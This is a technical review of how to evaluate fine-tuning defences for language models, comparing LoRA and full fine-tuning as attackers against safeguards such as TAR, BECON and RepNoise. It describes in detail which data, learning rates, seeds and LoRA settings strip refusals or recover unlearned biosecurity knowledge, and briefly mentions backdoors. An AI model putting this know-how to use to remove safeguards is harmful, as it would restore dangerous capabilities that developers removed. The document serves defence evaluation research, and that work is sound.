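# Choosing the attacker when evaluating fine-tuning defences: why LoRA and full fine-tuning can give very different robustness numbers

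## What a fine-tuning defence promises and how it is tested

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, at great expense. Anyone with access to the result can then continue the training cheaply on a small set of examples: questions from a firm's customers, say, each paired with a good answer. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until the wanted answers become likely. Write θ for the weights at the start and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the prompts and their target responses. Fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

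−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where p is the probability of the target response under the changed weights. Nothing in this expression separates harmless targets from harmful ones.

Developers use the same kind of training to make models safe. In refusal training, they teach a model to decline dangerous requests. In unlearning, they train it to do badly on hazardous knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons, while keeping its other abilities. Both safeguards depend on particular weight values, which anyone who can train the model further can change.

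Removing a model's safeguards can take very little data or money. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a commercial model from OpenAI, on ten examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though to a lesser extent.

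Unlearning has fared no better. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that answered 70% of a set of hazardous-biology questions correctly. Unlearning cut its accuracy to between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The most damaging of six attacks on the weights or internal activations then brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning could be enough to restore this accuracy. The eighth model reached only 36%, but its text was often not fluent.

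A likely reason is that the knowledge was never removed. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined Representation Noising (RepNoise), a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers towards random noise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned the defended model on 100 harmless examples, and its ability to answer harmful questions largely returned. Those examples contained no harmful answers to learn from, so the training presumably restored access to knowledge the model still had.

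### The defender's aim and the attacker's four choices

A fine-tuning defence is a change that a developer makes to a model before release so that later training cannot easily restore harmful behaviour or removed knowledge. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), who introduced the TAR defence in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ask for high safety and high general capability at release, and high safety after an attacker has trained the model. The capability requirement rules out defences such as overwriting the weights with noise, which would resist attack but make the model useless.

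*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a defence. The model should resist harmful training. It should stay about as good at harmless tasks as it was before the defence. Its resistance should extend to harmful data that the defender never saw. Honest users should still be able to fine-tune it, though the paper treats this condition as optional.

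They also separate strong resistance from weak. Under strong resistance, no number of training steps pushes harmfulness past a threshold that the defender sets. Under weak resistance, an attacker could pass the threshold, but only with more steps than they have the compute to run. TAR is meant to provide weak resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, for example enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. That seems fair, since anyone able to train a comparable model from scratch has no need to break this one.

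A claim of resistance is therefore a claim about a particular attacker. Qi and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, compare it with the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Leave out the tools and the time, and the rating means little. For fine-tuning, four choices define the attacker:

- Data: what the attacker trains on, and how much of it. The examples may be harmful, harmless or a mixture.
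- Update operator: which weights the attacker may change, and in what form. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a compact correction to them. Partial fine-tuning trains only some layers or modules, and linear probing trains only an output layer on top of a frozen network.
- Optimiser settings: the learning rate, which sets how far the trained weights move at each step, together with its schedule, the batch size and the optimisation algorithm.
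- Budget: how many steps, or passes through the data (epochs), the attacker can pay for, and how many attempts.

One complete setting of an attacker is a configuration, and a search over many configurations for the most damaging one is a sweep.

A defence can look nearly perfect against a short attack but much weaker when the same attack runs for longer. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested its own defence, BECON, by attacking a protected model with LoRA. After 5 epochs of harmful training, 1% of the model's responses to malicious questions were harmful. After 100 epochs, 52.5% were.

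### The quantity to measure

Let C be the set of configurations that a claim covers, θ_D the weights of the defended model, and θ_c its weights after an attack with configuration c. Let H be the harmfulness score and U a measure of general ability. The quantity of interest is the worst case:

max H(θ_c) over all c in C, subject to U(θ_c) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(θ_D).

The condition on the right is the utility constraint, and δ is the largest share of general ability that a successful attack may destroy. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply this recipe in *TamperBench*, with δ set to 10% and a 40-trial sweep for each pairing of model and attack. They tested 21 open models, five of them with published defences. The worst-case harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.74 for every model.

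Evaluations constrain utility because an attack can score high on harmfulness while badly damaging the model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the constraint and searched only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut the general-knowledge accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to everything and still be of little use to anyone with a dangerous project. Hossain and colleagues concede that a real attacker may not always need to preserve ability, and relaxing δ to 20% raised the harmfulness scores further.

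The baseline also matters, because the constraint compares the attacked model with the defended one. If the defence has already damaged the model, the attacker has little ability left to preserve. In the same benchmark, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the utility test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, though part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Evaluations should therefore report how much utility the defence itself removed alongside the worst-case harmfulness score.

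No sweep tries every configuration, so the highest score an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case. A single successful attack within C refutes a claim of protection, but a failed sweep supports the claim only as far as the sweep was a good one. Rosati and colleagues recommend sweeping the learning rate from a value too low for any learning to one high enough to ruin the model, which makes it likely that the most damaging value lies in between.

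### The measures

StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, consists of 313 requests that a safe model should decline and an automated judge, itself a language model. The judge decides whether a response refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

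A refusal scores 0. A response that complies and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. The StrongREJECT judge is designed to give a rambling answer with nothing usable in it a 0 as well, because many earlier judges counted anything short of an explicit refusal as a success. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.58 for a search for refusal phrases.

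The measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and scored the replies in several ways. Counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 96%, while a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

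BeaverTails is a collection of more than 300,000 human-labelled question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm. Researchers take attack data and test questions from it, and a trained classifier scores the answers. Papers report the results on different scales. Qi and colleagues (2025) report an average score between 0 and 1, while the BECON paper reports the percentage of 699 test questions that got a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is overlap between the subsets widely used to build a defence, attack it and score the result, and they built separate ones.

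The usual measure for removed knowledge is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to the hazardous details, but not the details themselves. If accuracy stays near 25% after an attack, the attack has recovered nothing that the test can detect, and if it reaches the undefended model's accuracy, the attack has recovered essentially all the knowledge that the test measures.

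A low score can be misleading, however. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions under the standard prompt. When Qi and colleagues (2025) put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its answers from the full text, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

The usual utility tests are MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Neither measures everything a user might care about, but MMLU-Pro tracks other abilities fairly well under attack. In the TamperBench experiments, when MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding did too in 79% to 89% of cases.

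### Who picks the operator

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the attacker makes all four choices. Nobody can force someone who has the weights to use LoRA, or stop them from using it. A claim about open weights that is based on tests with only one operator therefore does not cover attackers who use another.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never sees the weights. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, the number of epochs was the only training setting customers controlled. An attacker using such a service chooses the data and some of the training budget, while the provider chooses the fine-tuning method. If the provider trains only with LoRA, a LoRA-only test is the right one, and a failure under full fine-tuning is irrelevant to the defence's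 claim. The provider can also screen the data or repair the model after training, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

Some of the BECON experiments fit this setting. Nguyen and colleagues mixed harmful examples into 1,000 training examples for a harmless task, and trained with LoRA throughout. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the defended model gave harmful answers to 3.7% of the test questions, compared with 23.9% for a model with ordinary safety training. This is decent evidence about a service that trains this way, but it would no longer be if the provider switched from LoRA to another training method or if the weights leaked.

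### Accidents and adversaries

A developer may want a defence against two kinds of failure. A well-meaning user may fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts and remove some of its refusals without noticing, or someone may set out to remove them. Qi and colleagues (2025) call the first an average-case safety problem and the second a worst-case security problem.

To test for accidental damage, an evaluator should measure how often ordinary fine-tuning jobs cause damage, and how much. The tests should use the data, operators and learning rates that ordinary users choose, and an average over these choices is informative. If most of those users train with LoRA, most of the tests should use LoRA.

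A determined adversary tries several configurations, checks each result and keeps the best. If a single run breaks a defence one time in five, the probability that at least one of five independent runs breaks it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect with RepNoise in 2025 when they repeated the original paper's attack five times, changing only the random order of the training data. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs came out almost level with the undefended model. Averaging the runs would have hidden how much harm an adversary could achieve.

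A defence can reduce the harm that fine-tuning causes by accident without stopping an attacker who fine-tunes the model to be harmful. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called CRL, which retrains a model's internal representations of harmful content. After harmless fine-tuning, the defended model averaged 0.26 on StrongREJECT, against 0.35 for the undefended one. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85. A developer could honestly advertise the first result, as long as it was clear that the benefit didn't extend to malicious fine-tuning.

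### The puzzle

The choice of operator matters because different operators can produce different results. In the original tests of TAR, the defended model held up better against full fine-tuning than against LoRA, which largely broke it, even though the data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps were the same. BECON appears to show the same pattern, with the share of harmful answers reaching about 55% under LoRA but never rising above 6% under full fine-tuning.

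Full fine-tuning did less damage than LoRA, which is unexpected because it can reach any set of weights that LoRA can reach, and many more.

The BECON attackers, however, differed in more than their operator. The full fine-tuning attacks used only 100 harmful examples, at most five epochs and learning rates no higher than 0.00001. The LoRA attacks ran to 100 epochs in one sweep and to a learning rate a hundred times higher in another. At 0.00001, the highest rate that both tried, the ranking reverses, with 1.0% harmful answers under LoRA and 4.9% under full fine-tuning. Whether the same defended model looks protected can depend on the operator, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers alone how much of the difference comes from the operator and how much from the way the experimenters set up each attack.

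## What linear probes, LoRA, partial and full fine-tuning can change

A language model consists mostly of large matrices. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix. Let W₀ be one such matrix as the defender released it, with m rows and n columns. The update operator determines which matrices W an attacker can replace W₀ with.

Full fine-tuning changes every entry:

W = W₀ + ΔW, with all of ΔW free.

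Partial fine-tuning applies a mask M, a matrix of zeros and ones that multiplies the change entry by entry:

W = W₀ + M ⊙ ΔW.

In practice M is usually all ones in the layers or modules that the attacker trains and all zeros elsewhere. Training a small share of the parameters can work nearly as well as training all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the method, lists results for RoBERTa, an early language model with 125 million parameters. Training only its biases, about 0.1 million constants that the layers add to their outputs, gave an average score of 85.2 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

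LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a constant. B starts at zero and A starts with random entries, so the model behaves exactly as released until training begins.

A linear probe trains only the weights w of an output layer, which acts on the network's final internal representation of the input, its features φ(x):

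output = w φ(x).

Full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters for the same matrix, or 0.8% as many. A linear probe that chooses between four answers from 4,096 features trains 16,384 parameters for the entire model.

However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to what an operator can change. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) uses 400-million-parameter models whose output layer maps 1,024 features to a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens. A linear probe of that size would have 51.6 million parameters, more than six times the 8.1 million in the paper's LoRA adapters, but it could not change any features inside the network.

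### Every LoRA result is a possible full fine-tuning result

After training with LoRA, an attacker can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and store the sum. Hu and colleagues recommend this because the merged model runs as fast as the original. The merged matrix has the same shape as W₀, so full fine-tuning could in principle have produced it.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and BA can never have a rank above r. The reachable weights are therefore nested:

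{changes of rank at most 16} ⊂ {changes of rank at most 64} ⊂ {all changes}.

At the highest possible rank, LoRA can make any change to the matrices it adapts. Full fine-tuning can make every change that LoRA or partial fine-tuning can, but LoRA can't make every change that partial fine-tuning can. An attacker who trains one layer freely can give that layer a change of any rank, while a LoRA attacker can change every layer, but each only by a low-rank matrix. A linear probe that retrains the model's own output layer is a form of partial fine-tuning, and common LoRA set-ups can't reproduce it because they don't change that layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the methods after reinforcement learning (training on rewards instead of target answers) and found that full fine-tuning had changed both the output layer and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, while LoRA had left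 both identical to the original.

If attackers could search these sets perfectly, full fine-tuning would always be at least as strong as LoRA, because it can reach any weights that LoRA can. A successful LoRA attack therefore proves that harmful weights exist within reach of anyone who can change every parameter, however well the defence held up when the evaluator ran full fine-tuning.

But a training run follows only one path through the weights that its fine-tuning method can reach. It starts at the defended weights and stops after perhaps a few hundred steps. The method and the optimiser determine the direction of each step, and nothing steers a full fine-tuning run towards the weights that LoRA would have found. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) makes a similar point about its own results. Its full fine-tuning runs ended in high-rank changes, which shows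 that full fine-tuning does not typically find good low-rank solutions, even though they may exist. A defence can add to the difference between methods by slowing training more along the directions that one method uses than along those that another uses.

### LoRA's first step

The two operators part ways at the very first step. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent under full fine-tuning changes the matrix by

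ΔW = −ηG.

Under LoRA, the loss depends on B and A only through (α/r)BA. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the two gradients with the chain rule (ᵀ marks a transposed matrix):

- gradient for B: (α/r) G Aᵀ
- gradient for A: (α/r) Bᵀ G

Since B is zero at the start, A's gradient is zero and A does not move. B moves from zero to −η(α/r)GAᵀ. Multiplying B by A and scaling by α/r gives the change in the weights:

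ΔW = −η(α/r)² G AᵀA.

The extra factor AᵀA removes part of the gradient. Suppose a 2-by-2 weight matrix has a gradient with rows (3, 4) and (1, 2), and its rank-1 adapter has A = (1, 0) and α/r = 1. Full fine-tuning changes the weights by −η times the whole gradient, while LoRA changes them by −η times a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). The LoRA update therefore changes how the layer responds to its first input but not to its second.

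Each row of the first LoRA update is a combination of the rows of A, so it lies in the row space of A. When the rows of A are perpendicular and of length 1, AᵀA is exactly the projection onto that space. For a random A with few rows and many columns, it is close to a multiple of the projection. With rank 16 and 4,096 columns, a random projection keeps on average 16/4,096, or about 0.4%, of the gradient's squared length. A higher learning rate can make up for the lost length but can't restore the missing directions.

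Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the first update is no longer an exact projection of G, but A still does not change and the update still lies in A's row space.

From the second step on, B is nonzero, so A also receives a gradient and its row space starts to change. LoRA is therefore not limited to A's random initial directions, although the total weight change never exceeds rank r. As B grows, changes to A also affect the output more, so the same learning rate produces larger changes later in the run.

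Some evidence suggests that this path matters in its own right. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that in some settings LoRA's performance suffers more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grows. Raising the rank did not help, so a shortage of reachable weights is an unlikely cause. The study attributes the difference to the training dynamics of a product of two matrices. *LoFT*, by Tastan and colleagues, changes the optimiser so that Adam's running averages match those of full fine-tuning, projected into LoRA's subspace. This substantially narrowed the performance gap while keeping the update low-rank.

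### Rank, alpha and target modules

"LoRA" describes a family of attackers, and three settings besides the learning rate separate its members.

The rank of a LoRA adapter limits how many independent directions each matrix can change in, and therefore how much the adapter can learn. Biderman and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. After four epochs, the model solved 36% of the test problems with rank 16, 42% with rank 64 and 50% with rank 256, which matched the best full fine-tuning run. On easier or smaller tasks, raising the rank stops helping sooner. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained on 5,000 examples per task and found little gain above rank 64.

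In LoRA, α multiplies the whole update. Hu and colleagues treat tuning α as roughly the same as tuning the learning rate when the optimiser is Adam. Both settings scale the first updates, but the learning rate also determines how quickly the matrix A moves away from its random start. An attacker who doubles α and halves the learning rate changes the weights at the same speed at first, but A stays near its initial directions for longer.

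Researchers disagree about the best value of α. In a joint sweep at rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that α = 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate they tried, and they recommend setting α to twice the rank. O'Neill and colleagues found that α = 32 was best in every case they tested. The models, tasks and learning rates differed, so neither choice is a safe default for an attack on a new model.

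The target modules are the matrices that receive adapters. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates between attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of the parameters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which now seems a poor choice for a strong attacker. Thinking Machines compared adapters of about the same size on Llama-3.1-8B, using rank 256 on attention (250 million parameters) and rank 128 on the MLPs (240 million). The MLP adapters learned clearly better, and adding attention adapters to them did not help further. A defence that withstands attention-only adapters may therefore still fail against other LoRA attacks.

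### What each method does to the weights

Biderman and colleagues swept the learning rate for each method before comparing them. When they continued training Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning reached 26% on the programming problems and LoRA at rank 256 reached 22%. But full fine-tuning also caused more forgetting, meaning loss of earlier abilities. The model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 0.545 after full fine-tuning and 0.617 after LoRA. When the training data was mathematics instead, the two methods caused almost equal forgetting, at least when LoRA's rank was 256.

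They also found that capturing 90% of the variation in a typical weight change from full fine-tuning during the code training took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than most LoRA users choose. This may not be a serious handicap for LoRA. Adding small random noise to a weight matrix produced a similar spread of variation, so much of the rank may contribute nothing to the task.

Shuttleworth and colleagues asked whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They trained RoBERTa with LoRA and with full fine-tuning to about the same accuracy on six tasks, and LoRA still forgot less. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, even though its accuracy on the new task was similar.

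Their explanation relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each one a strength. LoRA often added strong directions unlike any of the original ones, which they named intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never did. In a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This cut the forgetting caused by fine-tuning by a third and lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by only 0.1%. The result is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting because it comes from an intervention, not only a correlation.

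Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong a new direction must be to become an intruder. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and even the strongest new direction stayed 100 to 200 times below the threshold. LoRA concentrated a comparable amount of change in at most r directions, which often crossed the threshold. How often they did so depended heavily on the model. With the same recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the layers of Mistral-7B but in none of those of OLMo-2-7B.

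Halving the learning rate on Mistral cut the share from 91% to 27%. It also reduced forgetting, measured by how badly the model predicted ordinary text, by about three quarters, and the model did no worse on its new task. So LoRA preserves a model's abilities only under some combinations of model and settings. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that performance on the original domain dropped substantially after ordinary LoRA training.

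Results conflict on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when a model learns several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next, and found that the model degraded faster under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar model, with average forgetting of 0.6% under LoRA and 19.9% under full fine-tuning. But LoRA's final accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so it forgot less partly because it learned less. Most attacks on a defence consist of a single fine-tuning job, so the single-task results are a better guide to them.

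Recent studies have found a much smaller gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in how well they learn a new task than earlier work did. Thinking Machines found that the two performed equally on typical fine-tuning datasets when LoRA covered all layers and had enough capacity for the data. O'Neill and colleagues compared the methods in 72 matched pairs across nine models. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in every pair, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Alderete and colleagues first measured a lead of two percentage points for full fine-tuning, but it disappeared when they chose both learning rates by the same search. Variants of LoRA also reach similar peak performance when researchers tune the learning rate for each, according to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026).

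### Expectations for a test

None of these comparisons involved an attack on a defended model. They suggest what to expect from such an attack, but only tests on defended models can confirm it.

A linear probe should be the weakest attacker, because it can use only what the frozen features already contain. If a probe answers questions about knowledge that the defender meant to remove, the features still contain that knowledge in an easily readable form. The strength of partial fine-tuning should depend on whether it trains the layers that the defence relies on.

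LoRA may preserve utility better than full fine-tuning, at least at moderate learning rates. If so, an attacker using LoRA would be more likely to reach the same harmfulness without violating the utility constraint.

Full fine-tuning may achieve more than LoRA when the attacker has a lot to teach the model, but its extra capacity should hardly matter for small attacks. According to figures from Thinking Machines, memorising text takes about one bit per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter. A hundred harmful examples of 300 tokens each would then contain roughly 30,000 bits. Even rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have 3 million parameters, enough for about 6 million bits. If LoRA and full fine-tuning give different results on an attack of that size, capacity is probably not the reason. Capacity may matter more when an attacker wants to restore a large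 body of removed knowledge from billions of tokens, which is closer to the code training in which LoRA fell behind.

LoRA may also fail against some defences. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a trigger phrase. It found that LoRA updates in models based on BERT and RoBERTa were much weaker than the strongest directions in the original weights, and argues that this lets a backdoor survive harmless fine-tuning. A defence encoded in those strong directions might survive a LoRA attack in the same way. However, the models were small classifiers, and Xie and Alanwar's results for Mistral show that LoRA updates are not always weak.

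The expectation that full fine-tuning becomes unstable sooner than LoRA is the most doubtful. It is plausible because full fine-tuning updates all the weights at once, and in the reinforcement-learning runs of *What Broke & Why* it moved them about seven times as far as LoRA did. But LoRA's best learning rate is usually ten or more times higher, and relative to each method's own best rate, the evidence tends to suggest that LoRA becomes unstable sooner. When Alderete and colleagues trained at twenty times the best rate, accuracy fell from about 87% to 68% under LoRA and only to 83% under full fine-tuning. The unstable runs that O'Neill and colleagues saw were all LoRA runs at three times LoRA's usual best rate, while full fine-tuning stayed stable at about three times its own. In reinforcement learning, however, Thinking Machines found that LoRA worked well over a wider range of rates than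 full fine-tuning did.

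## A defence that held under full fine-tuning and failed under LoRA

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) offers a cleaner comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning than BECON does, because some of the attackers in its tests differed only in which of the two methods they used. Tamirisa and colleagues built three defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one each for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and attacked each in about two dozen ways.

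### How TAR works

TAR starts from an ordinary unlearning method and then trains the model against simulated attacks, so that the unlearning survives them.

The unlearning method, Random Mapping, uses a forget set of text about the subject the model should lose and a retain set of text it should still handle. For each token in the forget set, Random Mapping fixes a random vector and trains the model until its internal representation of the token points along that vector. It also trains the model to keep predicting the retain set well. By itself, this hides the knowledge but does little to stop an attacker from recovering it. With Random Mapping alone, Tamirisa and colleagues measured 27.3% accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions before any attack and an average of 61.6% afterwards.

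Most of TAR's resistance therefore comes from the simulated attacks. Training minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) stands for the weights that an attacker reaches from θ, E averages over a set of training attackers, and the two λs set how much each goal counts. For biosecurity, the algorithm repeats the following round 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
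2. At several points along the way, measure how uncertain the copy is about the next token in hazardous text that the attack did not train on. L_TR is the negative of this uncertainty, so a lower L_TR means a more confused attacker.
3. Measure L_retain on the model that was not attacked. It rises if the model gets worse at predicting the retain set, or if its internal representations of that text drift from what they were after Random Mapping.
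4. Adjust the original weights to lower both losses, and throw the copy away.

Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over every possible next token, measures the model's uncertainty. A uniform guess over Llama-3's 128,256 tokens has an entropy of log(128,256), or about 11.76. Ideally, any attack on a TAR model leaves its entropy on hazardous text close to this value.

Step 4 approximates the gradient, because calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of 64 training steps takes a lot of compute for a model of this size. It treats Δ as a constant in attack(θ) = θ + Δ, computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original ones. TAR therefore learns only from the weights that its simulated attackers reach.

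An older approach maximised the attacker's training loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack but left it low later, so the attacker soon recovered. When they maximised entropy instead, the defence eventually worked throughout the 64-step simulated attack. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also kept the loss high for longer in a 1,000-step test attack.

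For biosecurity, TAR trained against six attackers. All six used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, ran for 64 steps with AdamW, and applied their full learning rate from the first step. Three used a rate of 0.00002 and three used 0.00004. They otherwise differed only in their data, which was either one of two biology forget sets or a sequence that switched from the retain set to a forget set partway through.

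### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 test attackers against the biosecurity model, each for 500 steps with three random seeds. After these attacks, the defended model averaged 35.2% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. Models with the four other defences in the comparison all averaged at least 61%.

The protection lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the hazardous ones, from 67.3% to 54.7%. Qi and colleagues, who re-tested TAR in their 2025 paper on durable safeguards, found much larger losses on other tasks. The defended model solved 4.8% of a set of grade-school maths problems, against 74.4% for the original, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. Fine-tuning it for some harmless purposes still worked. Training on economics texts raised its accuracy in economics by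 five percentage points and in biosecurity by only two.

The average of 35.2% combines two distinct groups of results. Eighteen of the 26 attackers left the model at 30% or below, close to guessing. The other eight reached between 43% and 68%, and the two strongest were the only ones that used LoRA.

Both LoRA attackers applied rank-16 adapters to all attention and MLP matrices. Each had a matching full fine-tuning attacker with the same data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The chemical and cybersecurity tests included the same kind of pairs, for six comparisons in all. The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions after each attack.

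| Model | Undefended | Full, rate 0.00002 | LoRA, rate 0.00002 | Full, rate 0.00004 | LoRA, rate 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 25% | 68% | 25% | 62% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 25% | 38% | 23% | 32% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28% | 36% | 25% | 34% |

LoRA recovered more than full fine-tuning in every pair. On biosecurity, the better of the two LoRA attackers came within three percentage points of the undefended model's score. On the other two subjects, LoRA closed between 30% and 60% of the gap between chance and the undefended score. The defence partly failed on those two subjects, but some full fine-tuning attackers with other settings did just as well there.

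Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA raised biosecurity accuracy against TAR by 43 points at the lower rate and 37 at the higher one. The same switch raised it by between 5 and 13 points against the four other defences. This suggests that only a small part of TAR's gap arises because LoRA is a better attacker at these settings whatever the defence. Most of the gap must therefore come from something that TAR does to the model.

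Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged the problem in an early version of their paper, which said that TAR was not robust to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of lower-compute methods that includes LoRA. The published version reports "varying robustness" to these methods and attributes this to the choice of attackers during training. That wording seems to understate the problem, since the biosecurity model went from 28% to 68%.

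### The re-evaluation

Qi and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model again, using the weights and code that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. They ran four attack configurations from the original study for 1,000 steps each. Two of the four differed only in whether they changed every weight or used LoRA. Both trained on the biology forget set with AdamW, a constant learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64. LoRA largely broke the safeguard, as it had in the original tests.

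The LoRA run also took about 20% less computation than the matching full fine-tuning run, by the paper's estimate. A defender therefore can't exclude LoRA by assuming an attacker with little computing power, since such an attacker is, if anything, more likely to use it.

The other three configurations, all with full fine-tuning, were stronger attacks than the original study had suggested. It had reported no recovery for two of them and about 45% accuracy for the third. Qi and colleagues ran each one five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. For all three configurations, the best of the five runs reached more than 60% accuracy.

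The original tests missed this because of a software fault, which Tamirisa and colleagues later found. The library that fed data to the model was overriding their random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders that had also occurred during TAR's training. Once they fixed the fault, they saw the same variation between 1,000-step runs. The published averages come from 500-step attacks, and at that length the defence still gave consistent results for nearly all attackers.

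At 500 steps, the three full fine-tuning configurations that Qi and colleagues repeated all left the model at 25%, but at 1,000 steps each of them could break the defence with a favourable seed. An attacker who can run 1,000 steps and make five attempts therefore does not need LoRA, although LoRA may succeed in fewer attempts.

In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning and found similar variation. TAR resisted better than a model with no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one initialisation and fail from another. A single run with each kind of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the difference between them, because part of any gap may be due to chance.

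When Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose software is widely used for fine-tuning, attacks with the same nominal settings also became more stable and generally more successful.

### The loss spike

To find out why some full fine-tuning runs failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size in two configurations that TAR often withstood. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspected that these gradients caused large, unintended weight changes that wrecked the model before it could learn anything.

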